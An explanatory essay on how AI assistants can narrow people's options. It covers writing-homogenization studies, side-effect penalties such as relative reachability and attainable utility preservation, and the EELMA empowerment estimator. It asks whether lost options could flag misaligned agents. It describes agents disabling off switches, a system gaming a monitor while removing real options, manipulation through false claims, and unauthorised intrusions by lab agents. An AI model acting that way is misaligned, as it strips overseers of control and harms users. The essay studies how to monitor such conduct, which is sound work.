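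Faas and colleagues suggest that an AI system might safely rule out ineffective actions as long as people keep some choice. They also warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices", small adjustments with little practical effect, to make people feel autonomous when they aren't. Ruth's two buttons, which both buy the same fund, are an example. The experiment didn't include any pseudo-choices, so it is evidence that the trick is a risk but doesn't show that it works. It is still a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys to find out whether an AI system is taking away people's options.

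People may react differently when they lose decisions they care about. Faas and colleagues cite a case study by Strich and colleagues of loan officers whose main task had become entering information into an AI system and telling applicants its decision. The officers started manipulating the information they entered to regain some of their power over who got a loan.

### Narrower ideas and writing

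Several experiments have found that people who use the same AI model produce more similar work. In "Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?" (2024), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He had people write argumentative essays alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays by different people were more alike when written with InstructGPT, but not with GPT-3. The added similarity came mainly from the model's text, and the parts people wrote themselves were no less varied.

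In a 2024 study of 36 people thinking up ideas, Barrett Anderson, Jash Shah and Max Kreminski found that participants had more ideas, and more detailed ones, with ChatGPT than with another creativity aid, but different people's ideas were more alike. Participants also felt less responsible for the ideas they came up with using ChatGPT. In an experiment on short stories the same year, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that giving writers ideas from an AI model made readers rate their stories more highly, especially when the writers were less creative, but also made the stories more similar to one another.

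Each writer may therefore gain options while the group as a whole loses them. Suppose ten writers can each think of three plots, and all 30 plots are different. If an assistant offers all ten writers the same five plots and they use nothing else, each writer has five plots to choose from instead of three, but readers will see at most five plots instead of up to 30. The writers could still have used their own ideas. Readers lose options only if AI-assisted stories displace others instead of adding to them. These experiments show a loss of variety, which puts options at risk but does not by itself remove them.

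Narrowing can also favour some people's ways of writing over others'. In a 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha, 118 people from India and the United States wrote about cultural topics such as food and festivals. AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western styles of writing, and saved them less time than they saved the Americans. An Indian writer can reject every suggestion, but then she loses the time saving, so she has to give up more than an American does to write in her own style.

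*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues, proposes that this narrowing of ideas could reinforce itself. Models learn from what people write, people pick up ideas from the models, and later models learn from what those people write. The researchers simulated this loop with language models and also examined records of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In those conversations, the diversity of ideas dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower.

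The drops fit the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a new version may attract different users or tasks. The loop also requires later models to learn from the narrower conversations, and a sudden drop on release can't show that they did. If the hypothesis is right, people would still be free to hold any belief, but they would gradually stop coming across most of them and no longer know those options exist.

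### Access to advice and skills

*Who's in Charge?* rated conversations only for potential harm, so it doesn't measure how often Claude gives people new options. Anthropic's belief that the vast majority of AI use is beneficial may well be true, but a low rate of harm doesn't measure benefit.

Accurate information can restore options that people had lost because of false beliefs. In a 2024 study, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people talk with an AI model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Under the definition in *Who's in Charge?*, these conversations made people more empowered. AI's ability to persuade could also be used to mislead people.

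Access to advice is less clearly a gain. In a randomised trial reported by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues in 2025, people readily acted on an AI system's advice about their personal lives, but this didn't improve their wellbeing. An AI adviser available at any hour gives a new option to someone who has nobody else to ask, even if it doesn't make her happier. But if she follows its advice without weighing it, she may be making less use of the options she already had.

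The evidence is stronger for skills at work. In "Generative AI at Work" (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers as their company introduced an AI system that suggested replies. The workers solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained the most. When the system was down, workers who had used it still did better than they had before it was introduced, which suggests that they had learned from it. This is good evidence that AI can increase what people are able to do, at least within one job.

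Other people may lose skills they stop practising. According to Computer Weekly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory. The report also describes "automation bias", the tendency to trust automated systems' output too readily. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists effects on cognitive skills among the report's predicted effects of AI on human autonomy. Someone whose skills have weakened still has her options, but she can't use them as well without help.

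In "Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning" (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how practising with AI affected the mathematics skills of nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who used an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without one. In a later exam without it, they did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it, a measured loss of skill. Another group, whose chatbot was designed to give hints instead of answers, did 127 per cent better in practice and about as well in the exam as students who had practised without AI.

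## Using loss of options to detect misaligned behaviour

Suppose a company runs a copy of Ruth's AI system for each of 100,000 customers, and a few copies have started to work against the people they serve. The company can't read a copy's goals, but it has a record of everything the copy did. If misaligned copies usually leave people with fewer options and well-behaved copies usually don't, a fall in someone's options is a reason to investigate. For this to work, the fall also has to show up while there is still time to act.

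Checking for lost options could miss misaligned behaviour or raise false alarms. The power-seeking theorem gives some reason to expect far-sighted agents with bad goals to take options from people, but a system that invents figures for a report misbehaves without taking any. Well-behaved systems also close options constantly, since booking one flight uses up money that could have paid for another. A system that planned to empty Ruth's accounts might serve her perfectly until the day it did so, giving no earlier warning. Or she might lose control so slowly that no single week looked unusual, which is roughly what happened to her.

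Much of the early technical work on measuring lost options was meant to stop robots and other agents from doing needless damage.

### Penalties for side effects

A robot that has to cross a room quickly may break a vase on the way, because nobody told it that the vase mattered. Designers can't list everything a robot should leave alone. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead subtract a general penalty from the agent's reward:

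reward − β × (how far the current state deviates from a baseline state)

where β sets how much the penalty counts. With a suitable β, the agent walks round the vase, which costs it only a little time, but still breaks eggs when its task is to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward any other way.

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent could get back to the baseline state. But then any irreversible act gets the maximum penalty, and a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which looks at every state the agent might want to get to:

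penalty = average over all states of max{0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state}

A state's reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise, each step needed to get there multiplies the reachability by a number such as 0.99, so a state two steps away has a reachability of about 0.98.

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, and ignore travel time and the robot's position. The robot can initially reach all 8 possible states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only the 4 in which that vase is broken, so the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. Breaking two vases raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking all three raises it to 0.875. The penalty rises with the damage, but each vase adds only half as much as the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, the tenth would add about 0.001, and the robot would have little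 reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from people, which again raises the question of who decides what each option is worth.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were worried about designers who give an agent the wrong reward and correct it later. If a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment, the correction comes too late. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it *could* pursue them:

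penalty = sum over the extra goals of |Q(action) − Q(doing nothing)|

new reward = ordinary reward − λ × penalty / scale

Here Q is the most reward the agent could still collect for that goal, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing. Suppose a robot has two extra goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing. A shortcut to its real goal would damage a machine and reduce the second goal's value to 4. The values change by 6 in total, so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 6/20 = 0.3. If λ is 0.67 and the task is worth 1 point, the robot scores about 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 by taking the shortcut. It will score more by taking a slightly slower route that damages nothing.

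The extra goals don't have to include the correct one. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to produce cautious behaviour in their small grid environments. They attribute this to overlap between goals, since a broken machine hinders many different plans. The result is encouraging, but each grid tested for only one kind of side effect, such as pushing a crate into a corner where it got stuck for good.

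Relative reachability penalises an agent only for losing options, whereas attainable utility preservation also penalises it for gaining them. Penalising gains matters when the agent faces shutdown. If doing nothing means that someone will switch it off, avoiding shutdown improves its prospects for every extra goal, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore that improvement. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with an off switch that the agent could disable. When they compared the agent's state with what would have happened had it never acted, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change left it alone. They also note that penalising every change discourages the agent from making improvements that people would want.

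### Choosing the baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and so does any alarm based on lost options. The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, can give the agent a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Once he eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so both measures led the agent to take the dish off the belt, although this did nothing for its own task. A system that compared Ruth's life with how it was in January would likewise have a reason to stop her spending money or moving house.

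The second choice of baseline is what would have happened if the agent had never acted. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But suppose a belt is carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting the vase off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. In the experiments, agents with this baseline often collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

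Turner and colleagues proposed a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is safely off the belt, the agent isn't penalised for leaving it there. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and when it breaks, doing nothing at that point wouldn't have saved it.

A measure that looks only one step ahead can also miss an agent disabling its off switch. Suppose an agent will be off in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only extra goal is to stay on. With the discount factor of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used, escaping shutdown is worth 250 points. But the agent could still disable the switch one step later, so doing it now rather than waiting changes its prospects by only 1 point. Their one-step version failed this test. The remedy is to simulate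 what would follow from the action and from doing nothing, and compare the two futures. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and crate environments when used with the stepwise baseline and such simulations.

A problem remained in cases such as driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee all over the car makes no difference compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

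This problem is much more serious for a monitor than for a robot driver. After ten years, Ruth can no longer manage her own affairs, and if her system did nothing for a month, her bills would go unpaid. Almost anything the system does leaves her with more options than doing nothing would, so it looks better against a baseline of inaction as she becomes more dependent on it.

A stepwise baseline can also miss a slow decline. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever a single change reduces Ruth's control by more than 0.2 bits, and the system makes ten changes that each reduce it by 0.1 bits. She loses a full bit without setting off the alarm. Comparing her current control with her control in January would catch this, but it would also set off the alarm when her choir closed for reasons unrelated to the system. A company could use both comparisons, but it would get more false alarms.

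### Whose abilities the penalties protect

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* and *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) both point out that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure what the *agent* can still do. This often doesn't matter, because a broken vase is broken for everyone. But suppose Ruth's system already has full access to her bank account and changes the password without telling her. The system can do exactly what it could do before, so neither penalty applies, even though Ruth has lost control of her money.

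One could calculate reachability for Ruth instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* explains that this may not be enough, since a state can remain reachable only because someone else brings it about. If an assistant takes Ruth's neighbour to each of four rooms in turn, he still visits all four, but his own actions no longer affect where he goes. Heitzig and Potham's capability score avoids this problem by measuring how likely a person is to reach a goal if she has that goal, and how soon. They describe the score as a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

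Both penalties are also hard to calculate outside small grids. The exact form of relative reachability compares every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states has a million pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced a more complex set of test environments, concluded that both methods needed further research before anyone could use them in large, changing worlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then got attainable utility preservation to work in large environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose patterns evolve by simple rules (*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, 2020). With only one random extra goal in the penalty, their agent finished its task and avoided many side effects.

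*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to agents built on language models. It keeps the penalty's form but replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be weaker AI models.

Other safeguards check only whether an action is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard that blocks actions that are hard to undo. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to software, which lets a tool's provider label it as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory. They could help stop an agent deleting Ruth's letters, but a tool that sends forms would probably not count as destructive, even when the form signs away her cottage.

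### Estimating an agent's influence from text

Song and colleagues developed EELMA, a method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 that estimates effective empowerment from the text an agent reads and writes. It needs no list of goals and no simulator. It takes three things from records of many runs: what the agent saw at one moment, what the agent did, and what the agent saw a random number of steps later.

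The same situation can appear in many different words, so EELMA first uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar meanings close together. It then trains two scores. One measures how well the later text fits what the agent saw before. The other measures how well it fits what the agent saw *and* did. Subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of

log₂ [probability of the later state given the situation and the action / probability given the situation alone]

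and the average of this quantity is the agent's effective empowerment.

Suppose an agent at a login page types the right password a quarter of the time, and reaches the shop's control panel if and only if the password is right. Someone who doesn't know what it typed would give it a 0.25 probability of reaching the panel. The right password raises that probability to 1, so typing it scores log₂ (1/0.25) = 2 bits. A wrong password raises the probability of failure from 0.75 to 1, so typing one scores log₂ (1/0.75) ≈ 0.42 bits. The average score over all attempts is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 0.42 ≈ 0.81 bits.

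Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on a small grid and on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could also calculate the true values directly. The rank correlation between the estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. Asking a language model to judge the scores worked far worse and gave values 10 to 25 times too high. EELMA also worked well when the researchers had a model reword every description of the grid. The results for the reworded puzzle are less clear, because the main text reports small errors, but in an appendix the average estimate drops to 0.025 bits when the true value is 0.295.

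They then asked whether agents with more influence do better at assigned tasks. They compared four language models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a collection of imitation websites. The correlation between influence and success was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites. It vanished on the shopping site, where agents could navigate easily but had to reason about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39, which could be chance with so few points. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, did worse.

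In the airline part of a customer-service test, larger versions of the Qwen model had more influence and did better. The relationship reversed in the retail part, where every version failed more than 90% of the time and the smallest had the highest influence scores. The smallest version kept inventing invalid commands, each of which produced a different error message. EELMA counted the variety of errors as influence, so a monitor based on it could mistake a confused agent for a powerful one.

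In one of the exceptions, a Qwen model did badly on an imitation of Reddit but still had a high influence score. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test environment and went to outside websites, most often the real Reddit. The high score is an error if the aim is to measure ability, but for detecting misaligned behaviour, high influence with little progress on the task is a good reason to look at what the agent is doing. This agent was probably just confused about which site it should use.

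### The log-in test

The most direct evidence that EELMA could work as an alarm comes from a version of WebArena in which the agent had to find a username and password on another page to log in to the shop's control panel. GPT-4o, with a memory of one step, logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did.

EELMA gave valid entries an average of 0.268 bits and invalid ones −0.094 bits. (True mutual information is never negative, so the negative value comes from estimation error.) Most of the evidence comes from passwords, where valid entries scored 0.154 bits and invalid ones −0.112. The difference for usernames could be due to chance, partly because the agent typed only 22 invalid ones. EELMA therefore identified an important moment without being given the information that passwords matter.

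Song and colleagues present this as a way to notice agents that gain access to more than anyone intended. But in the test, the agent's task required it to log in, and its instructions gave the address of the page with the passwords. If someone had forbidden the agent to use that page, the same keystrokes would have opened the same control panel and earned about the same score. EELMA measures an agent's influence but not its intent, so a monitor would also need a record of what the agent had permission to do.

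In 2026, agents at AI laboratories got into computer systems without authorisation, which is the kind of event an alarm like this should flag. The tests in Song and colleagues' paper use games and standard benchmarks, so they don't show whether the alarm would have flagged these intrusions. The paper also reports average scores, which can differ clearly between harmful and harmless actions even when the individual scores overlap a good deal. To set an alarm, one needs to know how many harmless actions score as high as the harmful ones.

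A deeper problem is that effective empowerment is zero when behaviour never varies, so an agent that *always* broke into the control panel could score lower than one that did so occasionally. The company could get round this by comparing each agent with a mixture of others. That works only if the misaligned behaviour is rare across the mixture, and copies of one model may all behave the same way.

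EELMA also learns from records, and its estimates stabilised only after it had processed about half of the runs in the dataset. A company could train it in advance and then score new actions as they happened. It would be least reliable for actions unlike those in the records, which may well include the most dangerous ones.

### Watching the agent, the user and everyone else

An alarm could go off when the agent's influence rises, when the user's options shrink or when a bystander's options shrink. Each of these triggers detects only some kinds of misaligned behaviour.

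| What sets off the alarm | Misaligned behaviour it could catch | Innocent cause | Misaligned behaviour it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's influence rises | It obtains a password it shouldn't have | It logs in to do its job | It misuses access it already has |
| The user's options fall | It locks her out of her account | She asked for a spending limit | It harms someone else on her behalf |
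| A bystander's options fall | It blocks appointments she doesn't need | She is ill and takes the last appointment | It copies his private files |

The agent's influence is the easiest to measure, because developers can record everything it does. It may also rise before anyone has lost anything, which leaves time to act. But almost any useful agent gains access and resources as it works, so a monitor that flags rising influence will often flag legitimate behaviour.

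A fall in the user's options is closer to the harm we care about, but it is much harder to measure. A company would have to know what the user could do if they tried, and they may not have tried for years. The user may also have agreed to the loss.

A bystander usually hasn't agreed to anything, so consent is less likely to account for his loss of options. But people often limit each other's options without wronging anyone. An alarm for bystanders would therefore need a threshold and some idea of what each person has a right to expect.

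The strongest warning sign is the system gaining control over Ruth's account just as she loses it, without her having asked for this. There are few innocent explanations for this combination. An agent that disables its own pause button fits the same pattern, because it takes an option away from people and becomes harder to stop.

### False alarms and misses

Suppose Ruth's four-year-old great-niece comes to stay, and the system locks the medicine cabinet. This reduces the child's options, so an alarm that monitors them will go off. An alarm that monitors the system's influence will also go off, because the system now controls who opens the cabinet. Yet any sensible person would have locked it. A designer could exclude medicine from the options that count for small children, but would then need similar exceptions for ladders, matches and the front door.

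A request meant to bind the user later is harder to deal with. Suppose Ruth tells the system in January not to let her touch her savings before her birthday, whatever she says later. In March she asks for the money, and the system refuses. A monitor who looked only at March would see a system withholding a woman's money against her will, so monitors should check for an earlier request. But a manipulative system might have talked her into making that request, in which case the check would wrongly clear the system.

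Manipulation can also leave every option open. Suppose the system falsely tells Ruth that her nephew is a gambler, and she stops asking it to send him money. Her empowerment hasn't changed, because a transfer would still go through 99 times in 100 if she asked for one. Her effective empowerment falls, but it would fall in the same way if the nephew found a good job and no longer needed help. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether what the system told her was true. *Who's in Charge?* looked at what the AI assistant had said in each conversation, so it could detect distortions of this kind, which counting options would miss.

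A measure of total options can miss a loss when a new option replaces the old one. Krakovna and colleagues considered penalising an agent for reducing empowerment and saw that the agent could swap one reachable state for another without any penalty. If Ruth's system cancels her place at choir and enrols her in a chess club, she still has two ways to spend Thursday evening, so her empowerment in bits is unchanged. Relative reachability handles this case better because it scores each state separately, so a gain in one can't cancel a loss in another.

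A capable system might exploit such gaps on purpose. If developers trained it to avoid triggering the alarm, it would learn whatever kept the score steady, and adding a few colour schemes for every real option it took away might be easier than leaving Ruth's options alone. Using the measure only for monitoring, and never for training, would make this less likely, but it would not stop a system that worked out what the monitor measured.

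### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate alarm will mostly be wrong if misaligned behaviour is rare. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is misaligned, and the alarm catches 90 per cent of those runs but also sounds in 5 per cent of the others. In 100,000 runs, this happens:

| | Runs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | 100 | 90 |
| Well behaved | 99,900 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8 per cent) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. Medicine cabinets and spending limits alone could push the rate above that.

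An alarm that is wrong 98 times in 100 can still be well worth having, depending on what happens when it sounds. If it shuts the system down, 1 well-behaved run in 20 will stop for no reason, and customers will soon demand that the company turn the alarm off. If it sends the record to a person who can check it in ten minutes, the company will need about nine and a half hours of checking to find each misaligned run, compared with about 167 hours if it checked runs at random. This only works if people keep checking properly after the first few dozen false alarms.

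Adding a second alarm helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the second is as accurate as the first and the company investigates only when both sound. If their errors were independent, 81 misaligned runs and about 250 others would set off both, so roughly a quarter of investigations would find a misaligned run. But a spending limit sets off both alarms, because it reduces Ruth's options and increases the system's control over her money. If half of the first alarm's false alarms also set off the second, only about 3 per cent of investigations would find a misaligned run. A record of what the user had asked for would probably help more than another measure of influence, because the most common innocent explanation for an alarm is that the user requested the action.

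### Tracking disempowerment across society

Some people want to measure disempowerment for whole countries. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking figures such as labour's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Someone could start collecting these figures now, but most of them measure how much people use AI, and heavy use can go with more control or less. If AI writes nine-tenths of a company's code, the programmers may be approving changes they don't understand, or they may be building things they couldn't have built alone.

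Applying a formal measure such as empowerment to everyone would have the same problems as applying it to one person. One problem is that it counts control people don't know how to use. For example, software that can produce any sound wave can make more sounds than a piano, but a piano gives most people far more control over music. A national count of possible results would wrongly rank the software higher.

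More useful figures would measure whether people's decisions still change what happens. Suppose officials in a benefits office approve 99 per cent of an AI system's recommendations. Either the system is nearly always right or the officials have stopped reading the recommendations. The office could find out which by mixing 100 deliberately bad recommendations in with the real ones. If the officials reject 90 of the bad ones, they are still in charge, but if they reject only 3, they are approving recommendations without checking them.

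Tests that plant errors tend to miss failures that their designers didn't think of. They can also miss cases where people notice an error but don't correct it. An official may let a bad recommendation through because she would be blamed if she wrongly overruled the system, or her department may take a year to act on a fault that everybody knows about. A realistic test would therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrected it. Interviews could help explain the results, though people aren't always good judges of how much control they have.

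Delegation that people are right to want is the hardest thing to distinguish from a loss of control. Ruth handed over her taxes and later her letters, and a survey would count both as decisions that AI now makes. One difference between them might be how easily she could take each one back. We could measure this with reachability, applied to her instead of to the system. Suppose each day of delay multiplies the score by 0.99. In the first year she could have resumed managing her pension within a week, which scores 0.93. After ten years she would need perhaps 300 days to relearn how, which scores 0.05. The score has fallen sharply even though the arrangement is unchanged on paper and she may be as satisfied as ever.

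Researchers could collect such figures for groups as well as individuals, for instance by having a hospital or council work without its AI systems for a day and recording what it could no longer do. They would still have to judge which losses matter. Few people could go back to growing their own food within a week, and hardly anyone thinks they should be able to. It matters more that a town can replace the company that runs its water supply, or that voters can reverse a law, because those options let people correct mistakes.
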